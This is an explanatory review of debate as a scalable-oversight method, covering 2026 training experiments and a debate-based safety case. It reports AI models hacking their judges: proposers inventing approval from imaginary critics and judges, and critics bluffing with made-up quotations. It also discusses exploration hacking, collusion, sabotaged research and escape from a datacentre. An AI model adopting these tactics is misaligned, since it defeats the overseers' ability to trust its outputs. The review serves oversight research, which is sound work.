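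The proposed rewards may discourage the most valuable criticism. Suppose the critic notices a subtle flaw, thinks it has a 40 percent chance of convincing the judge, and stands to gain or lose one point. Objecting earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while agreeing earns 0 as long as nobody discovers the mistake. The penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer would deter the critic from agreeing only if someone could detect the mistake without the critic's help. Reliable tests make this possible for some programs, but in other cases a judge who mostly follows the critic is unlikely to detect the mistake.

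The existing results show that a second opinion from a capable model can improve a weaker model's verdicts. But the models received no rewards and had little reason to mislead anyone, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the critic benefits from a wrong verdict. Another commenter noted that a critic from the same family as the proposer and judge may miss the same errors they do. The team thought this likely and planned to test critics from other families.

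### Having the debaters settle it themselves

All the debates in this section were free-form, with no rule that made the debaters narrow their dispute to one point. The limits of that format are the subject of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). A protocol published in July 2026 does focus on a single point of dispute, but it also gives up the contest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the idea from mediation, in which a third party helps people reach agreement instead of ruling for one of them. It works as follows:

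1. Two different models answer a question independently, each with an argument. If they disagree, the discussion begins.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each model reconsiders how confident it is, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the models agree or have taken five turns.
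5. The judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

The test used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the models they were judging. In the debate condition, the debaters could not change their answers.

| How the final answer was reached | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
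|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a separate case from each model | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge reads a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads a disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| No judge; always the second-named model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair. But debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better reading two separate cases than reading either kind of discussion. On average, the whole procedure was slightly less accurate than always accepting Claude's or Kimi's answer. Only GLM and Kimi did better as a pair than the stronger of the two did alone, by less than three points.

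The judge had almost no influence on these results. The two models came to agree on at least 96 percent of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The results depended instead on which model gave way. GPT-4o switched to the other answer in 86 percent of its moves, sometimes giving up a wrong answer and sometimes a right one, so the outcome largely depended on Claude. When both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, a judge who accepts every agreement cannot catch the error.

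The experimenters attribute success to calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Their evidence is that the squared gap between confidence and outcome was about 0.1 when models kept or adopted the right answer and about 0.5 when they chose the wrong one. These numbers don't show that the models were calibrated, because a model that always reported high confidence would produce nearly the same pattern. The experimenters counted "high" as 75 percent, which gives a squared gap of 0.06 for every right answer and 0.56 for every wrong one. GLM-4.6's figures were about 0.07 and 0.54.

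The theory behind resolution also explains when it should stop helping. Suppose the two models agree on the truth 60 percent of the time, agree on a falsehood 36 percent of the time, and otherwise remain divided. A judge who can only guess when they are divided will be right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a debate, where the models never agree. But a judge who can pick the right side in 70 percent of disputes should prefer debate, because with resolution it would be right only about 63 percent of the time. In the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude, resolution likewise beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and did about three points worse than debate for the stronger ones.

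Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are sincerely looking for the right answer. They think a dishonest model would be about as dangerous in a debate as in their setup, but they did not test this, and there is reason to doubt it. In their setup, a dishonest model could refuse to change its answer until the other model, which is instructed to keep an open mind, adopted that answer. The judge would then see two models in agreement. In a debate, the honest model cannot concede, so the judge at least knows that one model still disagrees.

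## Using verdicts to train a model: the 2026 experiments

Most experiments so far used the verdict only as a measurement and left the models unchanged. Earlier training runs tested only parts of Irving and colleagues' plan. Kovařík and colleagues' 2019 prototype identified digits, the debaters at Anthropic and in Arnesen and colleagues' study defended answers they had been assigned, and Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed during training.

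Three other projects in 2026 studied how a model's own answers change when a judge's verdict on a debate becomes the reward. Two trained models this way, and one simulated the training. All three used proposer-critic debates about a single answer.

### One training step

In Google DeepMind's version, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a training step on a mathematics problem goes like this:

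1. The proposer thinks in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, thinks in private, and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge, a weaker model, reads the problem and both texts and votes on whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, starting afresh each time.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. With six votes out of eight, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
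5. Training adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded texts more likely.

One model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, so both kinds of reward shape the same network. The judge is frozen.

In the last step, DeepMind's system picks one turn of the debate at random, has the model write several versions of it, and compares their rewards. Suppose the turn is the proposer's, and four solutions to the same problem win 6, 4, 8 and 2 votes. Their rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, with an average of 0.625. A typical algorithm then makes the solutions with 6 and 8 votes more likely and the other two less likely, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average. If the turn is the critic's, the solution stays the same and the system compares several criticisms of it.

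To see what the critic contributes, experimenters compare debate with two other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same judge but no critic, and provides a baseline that debate should beat. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer against the known correct one. This provides an approximate upper bound, since a judge without the answer key is unlikely to give better feedback than a program that has it.

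### How a model learns to fool its judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured how judge hacking develops during training without a critic. Models from the Qwen3 family answered questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and learned from a judge that had no answer key. The judge's approval rate rose from about 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The experimenters had suppressed the models' reasoning to keep accuracy low. When they rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead, approval did not become inflated.

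Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. For a model that is already right 95 percent of the time, the gap is at most five percentage points, so a task the model has nearly mastered can't reveal much of this kind of judge hacking. A useful test needs problems that the model often gets wrong but the experimenters can check. All three projects used tasks with checkable answers and, except in the upper comparison line, kept those answers out of the rewards.

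### Simulating training with many samples

Training a large model is expensive and has many settings that can go wrong, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a way to test debate protocols without training anything. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If a model instead writes many answers and submits the one the judge likes best, the effect is similar, and experimenters can see what sort of answer the judge favours without changing the model.

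For each question, a debater model writes 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each criticism. The judge reads each debate and answers with one word, yes or no. Its probability of saying yes becomes the score. Without rebuttals, the calculation then works backwards:

1. For each solution, find the judge's average score after criticism. An unoptimised critic gives all 50 criticisms equal weight, while an optimised one favours those that lower the score most.
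2. Rank the 50 solutions by these scores.
3. Calculate how often each solution would come out on top if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and submitted the one with the highest score.
4. Add up these probabilities for the correct solutions. The total is the proposer accuracy.

The proposer submits the solution ranked *r*-th from the bottom, out of 50, with probability (*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*. With *n* = 1, every solution has a 2 percent chance. With *n* = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18 percent chance, and the top five have a combined 65 percent chance. Raising *n* therefore optimizes the proposer's submissions more strongly for the judge's approval.

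A critic can change which program the judge ranks higher. Suppose the judge scores a wrong program at 0.9 and a correct one at 0.8 when it reads only the solutions. Training the proposer on these scores favours the wrong program. If criticism lowers the wrong program's score to 0.3 and the correct one's to 0.7, training favours the correct program.

In Arcadia Alignment's main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, was the judge. The 28 questions included programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The group chose questions that Sonnet solved in some attempts, but no more than 60 percent.

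Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so even a weak judge can guide selection well on some tasks. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

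A debate also uses more computation than a single solution, so the group tried giving the proposer the same amount of computation to think longer. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

### What a better critic adds

Choosing the most damaging criticisms made almost no difference to accuracy on average, which was less expected. In a follow-up comment, a member of the Arcadia Alignment team reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms helped a lot, while selecting the strongest criticisms added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Similarly, in the image experiments, averaging a weak judge's scores accounted for most of debate's apparent benefit. The benefit of averaging also makes the unoptimised critic a strong comparison, because its score is an average over 50 criticisms,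 while each new solution in DeepMind's training faces only one.

The average hides differences between questions. In one programming problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms of length *M* and moves at random. The program has to calculate the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. The proposer had guessed a formula from the one sample in the problem. In a weak criticism, the critic tried several small cases, miscalculated one and decided that the formula kept matching by accident. The judge still gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. In a stronger criticism, the critic tried two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the right value was 4, after which the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

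The formula is wrong, and the stronger criticism of it is wrong too. The right value for that case is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a calculation it had not checked.

Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because only some of the sampled criticisms contained a case that appeared to break the program. On another problem, even the best criticisms contained no working counterexample, and selecting among them reduced accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest overall benefit, and Arcadia Alignment says such a benefit may appear only on harder questions or when the proposer is under more pressure.

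However many questions are used, sampling can only select behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas training can build up a new habit over many steps. Because sampling treats each question separately, it also can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and then uses on all the others.

### Harsh critics in school mathematics

A smaller team ran real training on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of school competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or Qwen itself. In the short version of the debate, the critic responded once to the solution. In the long version, the proposer could then reply, and the critic responded again to close the debate.

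Proposer accuracy on unseen problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate ended up between the two comparison lines, as the experimenters had hoped. With Qwen as the judge, the lines were too close to tell apart, because that judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly at the start.

Meanwhile, in the long debates with the weak judge, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language, for example by calling a correct solution incomplete and below the standard of a proof. In the long debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same tactics also swayed the stronger judge, but more slowly.

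The proposer could keep improving while the judge rejected good work because training depends on differences between rewards. Suppose the judge at first approves 90 percent of right solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones, and later approves only 20 percent of right ones and 5 percent of wrong ones. Right solutions still earn more on average, so training still favors them. But the difference has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15, which makes learning slower and noisier. If the judge rejected everything, all rewards would be equal and the proposer would learn nothing from them.

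The experimenters blamed the rules for the critic's behaviour, because the critic gained from every rejection, whether or not the solution deserved it, and nobody could answer its last speech. They proposed heavily penalising criticism that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They also warned that their evidence was limited, since the plotted results came from one random seed and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the Qwen model had nearly mastered the problems before training, which is probably why the experimenters weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text).

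The project reports that each training step cost about $2.50 and used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. A run of 100 steps therefore cost about $250, and testing four designs three times each would cost about $3,000. Arcadia Alignment's sampling method involves no training, but it cost about $500 for a single question with rebuttals because it needed more than 52,000 calls to a much stronger model.

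### Google DeepMind's experiment

The most substantial evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which a Google DeepMind team published in August 2026. The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and the team held out half of them to measure progress. On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the held-out problems. The larger model started slightly lower and soon passed it.

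The team compared a proposer alone, a proposer with a critic, and a proposer with a critic and a rebuttal. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. This score is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance.

This score can reveal judge hacking that the reward doesn't. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The judge's score and the proposer's average reward are both 0.69. If the proposer then learns to make its mistakes more convincing, the judge might approve 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.95, but the judge's score drops to 0.15. The score also drops when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct work, as happened in the MATH experiment.

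Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's score steadily declined. Accuracy rose at first, peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The highest accuracy on unseen problems was as follows:

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | 71.7% |
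| Judge and critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Checked answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The model trained on checked answers scored 77.30, and the model trained with the judge alone scored 72.63, a gap of 4.67 points. Adding a critic to the judge raised the score to 74.74, so debate recovered 2.11 points, or about 45 percent of the gap.

This gain is small and comes from few runs: three without a critic, four with a critic, and one with checked answers. The team also acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty of the result because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

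The results after each run's peak matter more than the peak scores in the table. The team could find the peaks only because it had the correct answers. A team without them would not know when to stop training, because the reward would keep rising while the model got worse. The critic's main benefit is therefore that it greatly reduced the damage from training for too long.

This is harder to interpret because the runs also differed in their training settings. To keep two-player training stable, the team made each update to the model four times smaller and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. At any given step, the proposer with a critic had therefore practiced less at pleasing the judge, which could explain part of the delay in judge hacking. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because when the team played earlier and later versions against each other, the proposer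 seemed to have stopped improving after about 40 percent of the training steps, yet its accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

### What the proposer and critic learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write as if others had already approved its work. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent nearly all did. The judge also became less careful, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

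*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a sample problem about a secretary who types letters from a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, letter 8 is done. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 is always typed first in the afternoon, and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If *k* of the letters 1 to 7 remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct answer is 704.

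After its wrong answer, the proposer added a commentary in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge called the argument simple and correct. The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning and approved the answer.

The proposer did not develop this imitation when it faced a real critic, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In a sample debate from this version, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and calculated about 15.86. It had used a boundary value that no three positive numbers can produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The correct minimum is about 15.97, close enough that a judge who only asked whether the answer looked plausible would have had little reason to reject it.

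The critic also criticized ambiguous wording and made weak objections to correct solutions. In another sample, it accused the proposer of contradicting itself about when a rule for geometric sequences applies. The judge checked the derivation and dismissed the objection. The critic sometimes won a few of the eight votes with such objections, but rarely a majority.

### Word limits and instructions

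The critics' relatively good behaviour depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

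The team therefore limited criticisms and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for anything longer. Solutions and both sides' private reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although the critic became more aggressive and used more bold text at 150 words. The team now thinks that critics will probably learn to hack the judge during debate training unless the rules restrict the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge.

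Instructing the critic to be honest did not stop it from becoming combative. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the standard instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because every vote for the proposer reduced its reward. A critic instructed to present the strongest case against the solution learned the same combative style.

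The reward also overcame harmful instructions. The team told the proposer to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and at first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, the proposer stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The team suspects that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

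The proposer recovered even without a critic, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate, though debate again gave higher peak accuracy and a more reliable judge. The reward corrected only behaviour that lost votes. When the team weakened the judge and told the critic to mislead it, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. The team considers instructions in a prompt a fairly mild test and has not yet tried the method on a model that learned its bad behaviour through training.

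### When a rebuttal helps

To test a weaker judge, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to depend on the debate. Its verdicts stayed most reliable with both a critic and a rebuttal, and deteriorated fastest with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a critic and a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a proposer nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with a critic alone. In early trials, the rebuttal had not helped the normal judge.

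This supports the original idea that more argument can make up for a less capable judge, at least over one extra turn. But in two-turn debates with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. When the proposer could reply, it used capitals, bold text and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both. The team calls this a tentative positive sign, but admits that neither side learned the behaviour the team had hoped for.

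### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia Alignment found that a critic that merely follows instructions was good enough on most questions. The DeepMind team, however, considers it essential to train both sides together. In its early trials, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic at all.

Part of the disagreement may come from the critics' instructions. Arcadia told its critic never to concede, while DeepMind allowed its standard critic to concede. DeepMind's critic often did early in training, so a critic frozen at that stage would have let many wrong solutions pass.

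The amount of pressure on the proposer also differed. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives the proposer little chance to find a weakness in a fixed critic, whereas a long training run gives it thousands of chances. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a side experiment with only a fifth of the training problems. Judge hacking set in sooner, and the proposer's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. The team's explanation is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. This suggests that long training can teach the proposer general tricks that sampling cannot reveal.

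Neither finding is strong. Arcadia used 28 questions and had wide margins of error, and DeepMind's frozen critics appeared only in preliminary runs. A full training run comparing a frozen critic with a trained one, both instructed to attack, would settle much of the dispute.

Elasky and colleagues had found that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. To check whether its model could acquire this ability, DeepMind's team rewarded it directly for classifying solutions as right or wrong. The model learned to do this reasonably well, but it improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge changed its mind too rarely or its votes were too noisy.

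### One answer or two

Kovařík's holiday example depends on a rival answer, but the training experiments all moved away from using one. The MATH team tried debates in which each side proposed a solution. Since nobody assigned the answers, the two copies of the model often wrote essentially the same one, then agreed if the rules allowed it or argued about trivial differences if they didn't. With a single solution and a critic, there is always something to dispute.

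DeepMind's team tested comparison without debate. The judge read two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. The proposer learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, although the team had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the forced choice turned those preferences directly into rewards. One solution also received the full reward even when both were wrong.

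Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse in a different kind of task, training a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When each reward depended on a single investigation, the auditing model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model were more robust, although Rosu and Wang also had to include models without hidden behaviour to keep false alarms low.

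Both results can be right. Two investigations of the same model can differ in many useful ways, such as thoroughness and how well the findings are supported, so the better one is worth reinforcing even if both are imperfect. A competition problem has one correct answer, so a wrong answer is worthless however polished it is. Proposed experiments and research plans are more like investigations in this respect, so DeepMind's result is a poor reason to rule out comparing them. None of these tests gave a critic to each of two genuinely different proposals, which would be closer to the 2018 design.

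### A better proposer with a misled judge

In the MATH experiment, the proposer became more accurate while its critic became less honest and the judge less reliable. Whether this counts as success depends on what a team wants from the debate. Arcadia Alignment argues that the judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise, because a flawed reward can still improve a model as long as it pushes the model in the right direction on average.

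DeepMind's team defends a similar view in its account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In its plan, users receive only the proposer's first answer, and everyone else's speeches are used to produce a reward. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. A debate can work even if the critic lies, because a solution must be very clear and convincing to survive every attack.

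This argument is sound, but harsh criticism helps only while right solutions survive it more often than wrong ones. In DeepMind's trials without word limits, accuracy collapsed, so right solutions evidently didn't survive often enough. The MATH runs may have ended too early for this to happen. In both training projects, the model that users would later consult as a proposer also learned to bluff as a critic, a drawback that proposer accuracy doesn't measure. DeepMind's team notes that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate networks would double the memory needed. Nobody has tested whether the bluffing carries over to other tasks.

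Both teams could see the proposer improve only because they had the correct answers. Someone training a model to write research plans would see only the judge's approval. In the MATH experiment, the judge increasingly rejected good solutions as the model improved, and in DeepMind's runs without a critic, approval rose while the model got worse. For tasks without an answer key, the DeepMind team suggests measuring progress with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. That judge would have to be free of the weaknesses the proposer had learned to exploit, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes the errors it found as a blind spot shared by judges without an answer key.

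## From a trained debater to an answer someone can rely on

A model that has learned to win debates usually answers alone once people start using it. In Google DeepMind's plan, for example, the user sees only the proposer's first answer, and no critic examines it. But adding a single debate would not be enough to justify trusting the answer. Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP that someone who ran just one debate would have no particular reason to believe the result. A win counts in an answer's favour only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms, and a reader can't tell from the transcript which criticisms the opponent left out.

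Barnes thought the reason to trust an answer has to come from training. If correct answers win more often than incorrect ones, a model that trains on enough debates should learn to give correct answers. Debate can only bring out what the model already knows, so it won't stop a robot from walking off a cliff if the robot doesn't know what a cliff is. Barnes also thought debate was very inefficient at bringing out rules of thumb. A model may have found that some pattern held throughout its training data, but a judge could confirm this only by going through the data again.

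### The 2025 safety case sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Several AI companies have promised safety cases or similar documents for future models that pass certain capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues call theirs a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they use it to identify what is missing.

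In their scenario, an AI company uses the model for its own AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. To rule this out, the developer has to defend four claims:

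1. When both debaters play close to their best, the model's answers are wrong in only a small share of cases.
2. Training has brought the model close to that level of play.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the company uses the model.
4. That many errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

### A game that rewards correct answers

Nobody knows the true answers to the questions that matter, so the developer can't test the game by checking the model's answers against them. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and reply and has a judge assess every branch, which would take far too many resources to run. The developer needs a mathematical proof that near-optimal debaters reach almost the same answers as this procedure, and separate evidence that the procedure is usually right.

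Buhl and colleagues expected prover-estimator debate to supply the proof. Its guarantee covers only stable arguments, which survive small errors in their parts, and they did not provide evidence that real research questions have such arguments. They note that instability makes the system less useful rather than less safe, since the protocol returns no answer when a question lacks a stable argument.

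Even the full procedure could go wrong. Some truths are hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are promising. A debater could also use a term in different senses in different sub-claims, as happened with the iceberg in the OpenAI trials, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

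The procedure also depends on the judges not sharing systematic errors. The developer could look for such errors in trial debates about mathematics, where the answers are known, although good judging there may not carry over to other research. Nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

Barnes agreed with Filan that a model standing in for the human judges would need fresh human verdicts as the debaters improved. Buhl and colleagues add that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They would test whether the model is capable of such deception, but one capable enough to judge well might also be capable of deceiving.

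### Near-optimal play and models that hold back

To show that the model plays well, a developer can point out that further training no longer improves it much. This is weak evidence, because training can also get stuck far from the best strategy. The performance of DeepMind's proposer seemed to level off well before training ended, but this doesn't show how close the proposer was to optimal play.

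The developer also needs a proof that near-optimal debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and a reason to expect ordinary training to find them. For the second, Buhl and colleagues offer only the fact that computers can efficiently solve games of this kind when every strategy fits in a table, which isn't the case in debate.

They consider the main danger to be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Bob might know a strong objection to Alice's answer but never raise it, because he doesn't want people to learn about it. A run of 100 steps in the MATH experiment would involve 51,200 debates. If Bob raised the objection once in a million debates, it would have only a 5 percent chance of coming up in such a run.

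The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. The developer could take many samples from a trusted model, pick the best, and use it to estimate the least that the trained model should be able to find. The developer could also freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But Bob starts as a copy of the same model, so he may be holding back too. Researchers could also build models that hold back on purpose and test which training methods overcome it. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a real guarantee will need new techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

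The exploration guarantee is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody knows how to obtain a robust one, and Buhl and colleagues call this "a major gap". Even their view that exploration hacking is the main danger is "mostly a hunch". The judge's reliability is nearly as weak a point. Judge errors have already caused failures in experiments, while exploration hacking remains a worry about future models.

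The problem is at least well defined, because a developer has to measure how much reward a model is missing without having to decide what counts as scheming. But a guarantee that the model is missing little reward is only useful if the reward is sound. In DeepMind's runs without a critic, for example, a model that explored more thoroughly might just have found more ways to fool the judge.

### Training that never stops

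A model may behave well during training and differently in use, because the questions have changed or because it was only pretending to behave well. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to continue training while the model is in use. The developer uses debates to assess every answer and action, and after every *k* steps retrains the model with the same rewards as before. Unlike in DeepMind's plan, the model never works without an opponent. The supporting evidence is mostly practical, because the developer has to show that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

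Continued training corrects errors only after they happen, so it suits what Paul Christiano called low-stakes settings, in which a small number of decisions can do only a little damage. A setting is low-stakes if the largest possible loss from one decision, *ρ*, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, *k*, is small compared with everything at stake. (This *ρ* is unrelated to the sensitivity of an argument.) For example, if a wrong answer wastes at most one working day and the developer retrains after every 200 answers, even a model that is always wrong would waste at most 200 working days before the first correction, which a large company can absorb.

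With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system then grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions would raise this limit only tenfold.

In its forum version of the sketch, UK AISI lists three ways the agent could cause serious harm: false papers, malicious code hidden in its output, and escape from the datacentre. It works out the argument only for false papers. Since nobody can tell which errors the judge will miss, the argument assumes that every error does as much harm as possible. The developer then estimates how many bad actions successful sabotage would require, and calculates how likely the agent is to take that many in one run.

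According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), work on alignment safety cases has drifted away from practice in safety-critical industries. That work tends to justify a finished system, when a safety case should help people reduce hazards throughout the system's life. The criticism only partly fits this sketch, which specifies how to train the model and how to keep correcting it in use. But the sketch still has no argument covering two of the three routes to harm.

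### Ten thousand research questions

Suppose the agent answers 10,000 research questions in 100 runs of 100 questions each, and 1 percent of its answers are wrong. If each of the 100 wrong answers wastes a day, the company loses 100 days of work but still benefits from the other 9,900 answers.

Suppose that ten wrong answers in the same run are enough to sabotage a project. If errors occur at random, the chance that at least one of the 100 runs has that many is about 1 in 130,000. But a model that chose when to make its errors could put ten in each of ten runs and still have an error rate of 1 percent. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, as well as a low average.

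Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors in different runs from adding up. UK AISI acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate copies might also coordinate without communicating, because they share the same underlying model.

In a high-stakes setting, where a single wrong answer could be disastrous, an error rate of 1 percent makes disaster practically certain over 10,000 answers. A 99 percent chance of making no errors in those answers would require a rate of about one in a million. Continued training doesn't help, because it corrects an error only after the harm is done.

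UK AISI suggests applying the training to candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them. The agent would generate many candidates for each step, which could reduce the damage further. UK AISI thinks this might be enough to keep the error rate stable but wouldn't fully solve the problem of a single disastrous action. It also finds it plausible that judges make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, but has no evidence for this yet.

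A company could save money by debating only a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 answers. If exactly one of the 10,000 is dangerous, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling is better suited to estimating the error rate, but only if the debates are very accurate. If debates reject 80 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, a typical sample with 5 wrong answers and 495 right ones would produce about 29 rejections, and about 25 of those would be right answers.

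A company that knew how often debates make each kind of mistake could correct for the false alarms. But the number of rejections would typically vary by about five by chance, enough to shift the estimated error rate by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the error rate itself.

### Debating every answer before using it

The alternative is to debate every answer and use only those that win. The table shows what would happen to the same 10,000 answers, assuming that errors in repeated debates over one answer are independent.

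| Check | Debates | Human judging, at ten minutes each | Wrong answers left | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Random sample | 500 | 83 hours | 96 | 25 |
| Every answer, one win required | 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 20 | 495 |
| Every answer, three wins required | Up to 30,000 | Up to 5,000 hours | 1 | 1,412 |

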